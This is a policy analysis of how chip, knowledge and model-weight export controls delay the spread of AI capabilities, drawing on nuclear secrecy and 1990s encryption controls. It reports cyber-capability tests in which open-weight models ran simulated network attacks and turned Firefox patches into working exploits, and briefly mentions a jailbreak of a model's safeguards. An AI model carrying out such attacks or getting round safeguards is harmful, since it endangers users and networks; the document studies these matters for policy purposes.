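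Government institutes found similar lags in hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models in July 2026 and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before V4-Pro. AISI also tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been among the leaders, so it lagged the leaders by more than seven months. AISI summarises the gap as four to seven months, compared with six to ten for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025.

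The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached nearly the same answer for GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall.

Newer estimates don't show a clear trend. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry (October 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind as of 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These studies use different tests and different rules for what counts as catching up, so the higher October figure doesn't prove that the gap in hacking ability has widened since July.

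The true gap is probably longer than most of these numbers suggest. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. CAISI found a similar pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public set of programming problems, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 42% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, though the private test may simply be harder. Companies also hold back some of their best models, and a lag measured from public releases doesn't count the time those models spend inside the company.

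Even the most generous of these readings is well under a year, whereas the formula gave one to four years for an actor with a hundredth of the necessary budget.

### Why well-funded followers arrive sooner

The developers of leading open-weight models start with a smaller *k* than small actors with fixed budgets do. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about eleven times as many. The two models scored 148 and 150 on the Capabilities Index, and each score is within the other's margin of error.

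With *k* = 11, the formula predicts a wait of about seven months at *g* = 60 and more than two years at *g* = 3. Moonshot took less than six months. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, so this case can't establish the value of *g*, but it suggests that followers benefit from more than the general improvement in efficiency.

Followers can also raise their budgets. If an actor's spending on compute grows by a factor *h* each year, the wait becomes ln *k* ÷ (ln *g* + ln *h*). At *g* = 6, an actor that starts with a tenth of the necessary budget waits about fifteen months, or about eleven if it doubles its spending every year. Followers also hire experienced researchers and can use distillation to learn from the leaders' models.

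Some trends can prolong control. The leaders have raised their spending quickly. Pilz and colleagues cite $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and a reported $100 million or less for GPT-4 in 2023. As spending rises, new abilities first appear at prices further above followers' budgets, though this doesn't delay the spread of abilities that already exist. The leading companies have also become reluctant to publish their methods, which now spread mainly through leaks, parallel invention and employees who change jobs.

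A small actor can download whatever a follower publishes. The control therefore delays a terrorist group only for the shorter of two periods: the wait given by the formula and the lag of the best open-weight model. For most groups, the lag is shorter by years. Chip controls can lengthen that lag only by slowing the well-funded developers who publish their models.

### Chips for running models

One argument that chip controls will last longer is that a developer trains a model only once, but every later use takes chips. Sastry and colleagues' figure of a few dozen chips per copy is small for a single user, but a state that wants AI throughout its economy and armed forces needs many copies. Ten thousand copies at thirty chips each would occupy 300,000 chips. Pilz and colleagues note that a leader whose model is no longer better can still run more copies, or faster ones, and can use them for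 defence. On this view, chip controls still limit the scale of a rival's use after they stop limiting what it can train. Models that reason at length strengthen the argument because they move computation from training to use.

The argument is much weaker for a single harmful act. AISI's simulated network attack used up to 100 million *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who hadn't yet received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack. The same page includes an earlier finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match frontier models within a year.

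Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold each year, not counting savings from cheaper hardware. At that rate, a state with a hundredth of the running capacity it wants would close the gap in 4.2 years without adding any chips, though it would presumably want more capacity by then.

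There is little direct evidence on whether limited capacity to run models holds back the excluded state's developers. If it did, they would train models close to the frontier but ration access through waiting lists, slow responses or high prices, and foreign companies with plenty of chips would offer the same open-weight models more cheaply. DeepSeek's low advertised price suggests that capacity isn't a constraint, but the company could be selling below cost, and the price doesn't measure how many customers it can serve. Better evidence would be the number of tokens Chinese companies process and the share of their chips this uses.

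A change in US rules offers another test. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. The article suggests that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, but attributes part of that to leading developers' new defences against distillation. If the shortage mainly affects training, new Chinese models should fall further behind on private tests. If it mainly affects use, scores should stay the same but access to the models would be restricted, at least until Chinese-made chips made up the shortfall. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to run on Huawei chips.

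## Deciding whether to restrict knowledge

Better algorithms shorten the time a chip control stays effective, which gives officials a reason to restrict the algorithms too. Restricting them could help considerably. If an actor has a hundredth of the necessary budget, slowing the yearly fall in the compute needed from sixfold to threefold would delay it by another 1.6 years, slightly more than making compute ten times as expensive would. It is much less clear that a government could restrict algorithms effectively. The United States has twice tried to restrict the knowledge behind a technology, first with atomic energy and then with encryption.

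### Physicists' secrecy before the law

Physicists began withholding work on nuclear fission before any government asked them to. German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. Within weeks Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee at Columbia University, urged American, British and French colleagues not to publish fission research. His first attempt failed, partly because of poor communication with the French group. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that reviewed fission papers and sent the sensitive ones only to selected researchers. Journals would print them later under the original date, so nobody lost credit for a discovery.

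One of the withheld American papers on fission reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Quist suggests in *Security Classification of Information* that the American result might have changed the German programme significantly. But withholding the papers also drew attention to the American work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb.

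### Restricted data

The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, from December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress could not find a workable line between the two. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spying in Canada hardened opinion further, and the final Act restricted nearly everything. It created the category of *restricted data*, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. A 1954 revision explicitly added weapon design.

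Quist identifies two features that no other American secrecy rule has. Ordinary information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but restricted data is secret from the moment someone produces it, which lawyers call "born classified" or "born secret". The category also includes information produced by people who have never worked for the government or seen its files. The Act forbids a private physicist who works out how a weapon functions from passing the result to anyone without authorisation, and a physicist without a security clearance might not even be allowed to keep it.

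Officials mostly relied on requests. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut passages on the hydrogen bomb from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuge enrichment, and they did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also made it easier to release information. Before the act, the commission could publish restricted data only if this would not harm national security. Afterward, it had to find only that publication posed no "undue risk". From 1955 it gave companies access to data they needed for civilian nuclear power.

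Since 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary has been able to classify privately produced data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The Secretary first used this power in 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers. The Federation of American Scientists, which calls the policy "constitutionally questionable", says the most recent use was also in 2001.

### The *Progressive* case

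The government has gone to court only once to stop a private party from publishing restricted data. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the journalist Howard Morland to write about nuclear secrecy. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had no security clearance. Over six months he read public sources, toured weapons plants with official permission and interviewed employees. He then wrote an article describing how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy, which in March 1979 asked a federal court to block publication.

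The magazine argued that Morland had used only public information and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the press, barred censorship before publication on the basis of conjecture. The government replied that the article contained a core of previously unpublished information. It also claimed that public facts could become restricted data once someone combined them. Bethe swore that the design was not in the public literature.

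In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until a court decides the full case, to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb also takes a large industry and a group of able scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build a bomb sooner. Only five countries had the weapon, 26 years after the first American test. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would do serious but reversible harm to press freedom, while wrongly allowing publication could result in nuclear war.

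A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, one of which revealed all the key concepts the government wanted to keep secret. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake, and they had been on the shelves for several years. In June 1979, in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* ruling, Judge Warren held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and he kept the injunction in place. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them.

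The lawsuit itself also leaked information. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained to a senator that the government's sworn statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design, a confirmation nobody could have found in unclassified sources. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own design. The government dropped its case, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

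Because no appeals court ruled, the case did not settle whether the government may treat a private citizen's conclusions from public sources as secret, or whether "born secret" is constitutional. Warren's order delayed one article by about six months. Any harm from publication is also hard to find. Observers dispute whether any more countries have built a true hydrogen bomb since 1979. That record fits both the view that the secret mattered little and Warren's point that industry and skill matter more than an article.

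### Skill that documents do not carry

A leaked design may be of limited use to people who have never built what it describes, because they lack the tacit knowledge that Montgomery says a state needs to use acquired technology. Apprentices usually learn it by working beside someone who has it.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of weapons programmes and interviews with designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons development. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the weapon instead of copying it. In this qualified sense, they write, the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

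At first, the Manhattan Project's physicists expected fissile material to be hard to produce and the bomb itself to be simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated, as MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent.

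Later programmes are more ambiguous. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos. The Soviet Union still took four years to test a bomb after starting its full-scale effort in 1945, and Britain took more than five after its decision in 1947, compared with about three for the Manhattan Project. But both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so the dates don't show how much of the time went into acquiring skill.

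The need for tacit skill delays people who have the documents but lack experience, though they can shorten the delay by hiring someone who has done the work. A regime that relies on this delay therefore has reason to watch where experienced people go, as well as what they publish.

The need for skill does much less to limit the spread of encryption. Writing a secure program takes skill, and amateurs often get it wrong. But once an expert has written a good one, anybody can copy and run it without learning how to write one.

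### The NSA and academic cryptographers

When academics began publishing on cryptography in the 1970s, the NSA tried to persuade the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the work, to stop funding it. The foundation refused. In 1978 the agency also had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but the government withdrew the order after protests. These episodes and the warning to the engineering society led to newspaper stories about the harassment of scientists and to hearings in Congress.

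The NSA then tried to negotiate, working from 1979 with the National Science Foundation and the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to find terms that academics could accept. Under the resulting arrangement, authors could send the NSA their papers before publication and were free to refuse any changes it requested. Vermeer counts this as a success for a time, because both sides came to agree that some review was legitimate but should have limits.

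One person who rejected the arrangement could defeat it for everyone, as happened with a paper in 1989. Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at Xerox, had designed two fast encryption methods for software. Xerox submitted his paper for review, the NSA asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. One of the paper's outside readers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on an Internet discussion group.

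### Export limits and key length

The government had far more power over companies. Encryption had been on the munitions list since 1954, so any firm that wanted to sell it abroad needed a licence, and officials used the licences to limit the strength of the product. They measured strength by the length of the key, counted in bits. A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values. An attacker who tries them one after another at a rate of *r* keys a second needs at most

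2<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ *r* seconds

and half that on average. Each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. At 128 bits, trying them all is out of reach for any computer.

Under the 40-bit export limit of 1992, companies could either sell a weak product everywhere or maintain two versions. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, offered a version with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. Downloading the American version was so much trouble that most users, even in the United States, ended up with the weak one. The limit therefore also reduced the security of Americans, whom it was meant to protect.

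Researchers and activists then showed the public how weak the permitted keys were.

| Date | Key | Who broke it | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez, a French researcher | About 120 workstations and two parallel computers | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | Thousands of computers linked over the Internet | 96 days |
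| July 1998 | 56 bits | Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | EFF and the volunteer network distributed.net | The same machine and nearly 100,000 computers | 22 hours |

Netscape estimated that the computing in the first attack would have cost about $10,000. The 56-bit keys belonged to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard for civilian use since 1977. EFF's machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds.

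Export limits on encryption key length rose more slowly than attackers' computers improved. In late 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. It dropped this condition only around the start of 1999, after EFF had shown that a private group could break a 56-bit key in under three days.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

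The limits applied to companies that sold products, but in 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It let ordinary users encrypt email with keys far longer than the government would license. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for exporting munitions without a licence and closed the case in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. Officials did not try to stop exports of printed books, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition back into a working program.

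In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. Phones containing the chip would encrypt calls with 80-bit keys, which were far too long for public attacks to break. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and police with legal authorisation could obtain both halves. This arrangement, called *key escrow*, would have let officials permit strong encryption without giving up their own access.

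Civil liberties groups objected to the surveillance that the Clipper chip would allow, and companies doubted that foreign customers would buy phones whose encryption keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could get the chip's encryption while disabling the government's access. The larger weakness was that the plan was voluntary, so anyone with something to hide could use PGP instead. The administration had given up on the chip by 1996 but kept pressing for other forms of key recovery.

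### What the courts held

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program named Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. The case produced several rulings, and accounts often overstate the final result.

- In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco held that source code is speech for the purposes of the First Amendment. This allowed the case to continue.
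- In December 1996 she held that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires official permission before someone may speak. In 1997 she held the same about the Commerce Department's new rules.
- In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed by two votes to one. It stressed that its holding was narrow. The rules failed because they gave officials too much discretion over scientific expression in source code, and the panel did not decide that all software is protected speech.
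- In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit ordered a rehearing before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government loosened its rules before that rehearing took place.

Bernstein also challenged the new rules, and in 2003 the court dismissed his case, telling him to return if the government made a concrete threat against him. As a result, no appeals court decision striking down the encryption controls is in force.

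The State Department allowed exports of Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which contains printed source code, but refused to allow exports of a disk with the same code. In March 1996 a district court in Washington rejected the engineer Philip Karn's challenge to that refusal. The firmest appeals ruling came from the Sixth Circuit in April 2000, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas, but sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The government may still be able to restrict code if it shows a strong enough security interest.

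### The retreat of 1996–2000

The 1996 National Academies report gave critics of U.S. cryptography policy an authoritative source. Its committee included former intelligence and law enforcement officials, and most members had received classified briefings. The committee concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, even counting the government's losses in intelligence and police work. It recommended making products with 56-bit keys easy to export and opposed any law against encryption within the United States. It also found that the public could debate the policy without access to classified information, which weakened the argument that outsiders would agree with the NSA if they knew what it knew.

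When the President moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department that November, he kept one feature of the old system by exempting encryption from Commerce's usual test of foreign availability. Foreign availability is the extent to which buyers can get an item from suppliers outside the regime. The government did not accept the critics' main economic argument, and the order stated that exports could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products.

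The rules of January 2000 freed most commercial products and also let programmers post freely available source code on the Internet if they notified the government.

The government no longer tries to keep strong encryption scarce, but some duties remain, and through them it learns what companies are selling. Strong encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, and exporters have to classify their products. Some products need a government review before export, and others require only an annual report. Since 2021, people who publish source code have had to notify the government only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. Sellers need licences for encryption designed for military use and for many exports to embargoed countries, which in 2026 are Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

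### What the encryption controls achieved

American export controls on encryption could not limit foreign supply. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong methods that American firms could not freely export. A buyer who wanted strong encryption could therefore find it, though the count doesn't show how good the products were or how many people bought them.

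Estimates of the cost to American firms vary widely. The National Academies committee estimated lost sales of at least a few hundred million dollars a year. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, forecast in 1998 that the policy would cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. The committee's minimum is the safer figure, because the institute counted indirect effects as well as lost sales and had to guess how fast electronic commerce would grow.

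The harm to security lasted longest. Web servers and browsers had to support weak *export-grade* encryption to communicate with foreign versions, and many still supported it long after the limits ended. In 2015 researchers found two flaws that let attackers use this leftover support to read supposedly secure traffic. The first, FREAK, affected about 37% of secure websites with browser-trusted certificates when researchers disclosed it in March. The second, Logjam, affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most visited. Vermeer adds that in 2023 researchers found weaknesses linked to export-grade encryption in TETRA, a radio standard that public safety organisations use internationally.

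Vermeer judges that the policy very likely did limit the worldwide spread of strong encryption, though motivated users still obtained it. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for most of the 1990s it was weak or absent. Several more years of readable traffic were valuable to intelligence agencies that collect large volumes of foreign communications, and some officials counted the policy as a success for that reason. Nobody outside the agencies can check how valuable the traffic was.

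Export limits were only one cause of the slow spread of web encryption. In 2015, fifteen years after the limits were relaxed, well under half of the pages loaded in Firefox were encrypted, because encryption required money and effort from website owners. The limits probably delayed mass adoption by years, but this evidence doesn't show exactly how many. They hindered spies, terrorists and organised criminals much less, since those groups had the strongest reasons to find a better product.

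### Choosing how far to go

A government that is considering whether to restrict knowledge has four main options.

| Option | Conditions that favour it | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the knowledge | The state pays for the work and employs most of the experts | Outsiders rediscover it, or a prosecution confirms it |
| Ask for voluntary review | A small research community agrees about the danger | One person publishes anyway |
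| License products that contain it | A few companies sell products that officials can identify | Foreign sellers and free software replace them, or weak versions persist |
| Leave it free | A physical input or tacit skill still limits dangerous use | The input becomes easy to obtain |

Classification suits knowledge that originates inside the government, such as the dimensions of a working warhead. Extending it to private researchers is much harder, because officials have to find the work before they can suppress it. American policy has largely reflected this difficulty since 1985, when President Reagan directed that the results of unclassified basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that officials should use classification where security required control. The directive discourages creating a large category of research that is unclassified but still restricted.

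Voluntary review costs less and creates less resentment, but it depends on continued agreement. Biologists observed their moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, when the field was small and its leading scientists had called for the pause themselves. The genetics community was far larger by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from embryos he had edited despite public warnings and his own country's rules. Vermeer notes that other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. A voluntary arrangement can delay publication while experts assess a danger, but it can't keep a valuable result secret for decades.

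A licence condition also changes the product that companies make for everybody, an effect that officials in the encryption case underestimated. If the condition limits a civilian safety feature, such as key length, it exposes the government's own citizens to the same weakness. This doesn't happen when the limit applies to something that ordinary users don't need for their protection.

AI research meets few of the conditions for classification. Private companies employ most of the leading researchers, several countries have capable laboratories, and much of the underlying work has been public for years. A general "born secret" rule would cover research by thousands of people, most of it harmless. It would probably face the constitutional challenge that the *Progressive* case left undecided. It would also slow the academics and small firms who find faults in AI systems, while a foreign laboratory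 could publish the same idea a few months later.

A narrower restriction is more likely to work. Companies already keep their best training methods secret for commercial reasons, so a government can help them guard against theft without telling anyone what to publish. This would delay rivals longer only if they would not soon invent the same method themselves, but it avoids the harm of censoring open research. Voluntary review suits a small class of results, such as detailed instructions for misusing a biological model, where a few specialists can recognise the danger and most researchers agree that publication would do little good. For general algorithms, it is better to leave publication unrestricted and assume that chip controls will weaken as the algorithms improve.

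Governments need to decide separately whether to restrict trained weights. Anyone who copies the weights also gets much of their makers' skill, as with a cryptographic program. But only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so governments can identify those companies before any copy spreads.

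## Deciding who may have trained models

Training a leading model may cost tens of millions of dollars or more, but anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a network link of 10 gigabits a second can send in about 27 minutes.

Trained models differ from both nuclear material and encryption software. An inspector who finds plutonium missing knows it may have been stolen, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Encryption software is just as easy to copy, but one skilled programmer could write a new program, so officials never had a short list of makers to watch. Leading models have few makers, so officials can watch them, but once someone publishes or steals the weights, officials would have to find every copy.

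### Licences, security, staged access and open release

A government can require developers to get a licence before they send weights abroad. This binds companies that obey the law but doesn't stop thieves, so licensing also needs good security. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) describes 38 ways to attack a developer and sets out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable states. The size of the file helps the defender a little. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days instead of 27 minutes, which leaves time to notice the theft. But a company with customers around the world keeps the weights on many machines, and its engineers work with them every day, which makes them harder to protect.

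Under *staged access*, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and decides who may use the model and when. Vetted users, often people who defend computer networks, get access first, and others get it later or in a restricted form. If the developer misjudges a user, it can close the account.

Open release lets outside researchers examine the model, small firms adapt it, and hospitals run it without sending patient records to another company. Users also stop depending on the developer's government. According to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron warned at the G7 summit in June 2026 that if the United States could switch off its AI overnight, both the economies that rely on it and the American companies would suffer.

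However, a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. When a danger is uncertain, a short delay usually does less harm than a mistaken release, because the developer can still publish six months later. This argument doesn't apply to a model well behind the best open-weight ones, because withholding it protects nobody.

### The American control on weights

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to its control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs export licensing, described the new entry as a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight dual-use AI models". It applied to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

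Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a developer would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to any country, with a presumption of refusal outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips. It did this through a *foreign direct product rule*, which extends US export controls to certain foreign-made items that depend on US technology. Cloud companies were also told to treat requests from certain foreign-owned customers for help training a covered model as a warning sign.

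Published weights were exempt, so a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single laboratory in Brazil but not to post them for the whole world. The exemption followed the treatment of published encryption code and avoided a dispute like the one over Bernstein's program. It also meant that the control would have placed little burden on companies that already kept their weights secret for commercial reasons. It would have affected them mainly when they wanted to run their models in foreign data centres.

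Companies never had to comply with the rule because the department told its enforcement officials to ignore it on 13 May 2025, two days before the requirements were due to begin, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains. But the department left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, and The National Law Review warned in July 2026 that officials could revive the control without notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, had concluded in May 2026 that the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

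On 19 November 2026 a new rule finally removed 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule tightened the controls on chips and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The United States thus moved closer to a mixed regime, but it never tried the control on weights, so its history provides no evidence of how well such a control works.

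### What restrains exports now

The Commerce Department can still send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that a particular export needs a licence. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department used one to require a licence before any foreign person could have them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

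Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the order to an Amazon researcher's discovery of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, that might have let attackers use Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the same technique worked on models already on the market for months. On 26 June the department exempted a list of "trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still open only to approved American institutions later that month.

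The legal basis looks weak. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries and named no military-intelligence use. More basically, it is unclear what the company has exported when a customer abroad uses a hosted model, because the weights stay in the United States and only questions and answers cross the border. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order had needed no review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026).

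Two chip rules also restrain weights indirectly:

- Since January 2026, exporters of NVIDIA's H200-class chips to China have had to meet nine conditions. Under one of them, cloud companies that receive the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them.
- The November rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies. This can include computing rented by a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

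The November rule gives officials a further power to impose licence requirements by letter. WilmerHale (2026), in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, doubts that existing law supports the whole rule, since the department had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access that Congress hasn't passed. A future licensing system for weights would also raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any such system regardless.

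A letter can stop one company within hours, which is useful in an emergency. It is a poor standing policy because other companies can't predict what it will forbid, and it can't recall weights that a developer has already published.

### Distillation

Even if a developer keeps its model's weights secure, others can copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Any customer can collect those outputs. Distillation transfers selected skills but doesn't reproduce the whole model or remove the need for chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The review found that distillation in China had moved from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, with official encouragement.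 Developers elsewhere also use distillation, and it is not in itself illegal.

In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI reported an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits a change in the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

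Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse. Even if the accusations are accurate, they don't establish how much training on the disputed outputs improved the Chinese models. A direct test would compare the same model trained with and without those outputs, but only the Chinese developers could run it.

The two governments also disagree about the law. At meetings in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some collection might amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but promised nothing specific. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction firms that covertly distilled models on an industrial scale.

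Developers can make distillation harder without new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted users' ability to alter the history of a conversation and strengthened the separation between its models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that such defences should slow updates to existing Chinese models first, because those updates depend on post-training. He said limits on rented chips should do more to delay the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has missed its expected November release, but the defences and the chip limits arrived too close together for the delay to show which matters more.

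### Chinese open-weight models

By mid-October 2026 the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models. It also had not responded to the distillation allegations by adding developers to the *Entity List*, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American exports. Z.ai had already been on the list since January 2025. Zhou describes a narrower response made up of bans on government purchases, technical defences against distillation and support for American open-weight models.

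A ban would have to reach many users. According to The National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for roughly 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Adding a developer to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American goods for its next model, but copies of its last model would remain on users' computers. Khawam likewise argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at certain points.

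The Chinese government may have more influence over this supply. In July its commerce ministry was reportedly talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting transfers of weights and training data abroad, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. A proposal for new export controls followed. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing could stop the outflow, though it isn't doing so now. Stopping it could increase the lag of open-weight models more than any American measure has, but the models already published would remain in use.

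### Restricting for a while

Even if every barrier around a model eventually fails, a government can use the time before then. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an *adaptation buffer*, which lasts from when people know what an AI system will soon let attackers do until attackers can get such a system.

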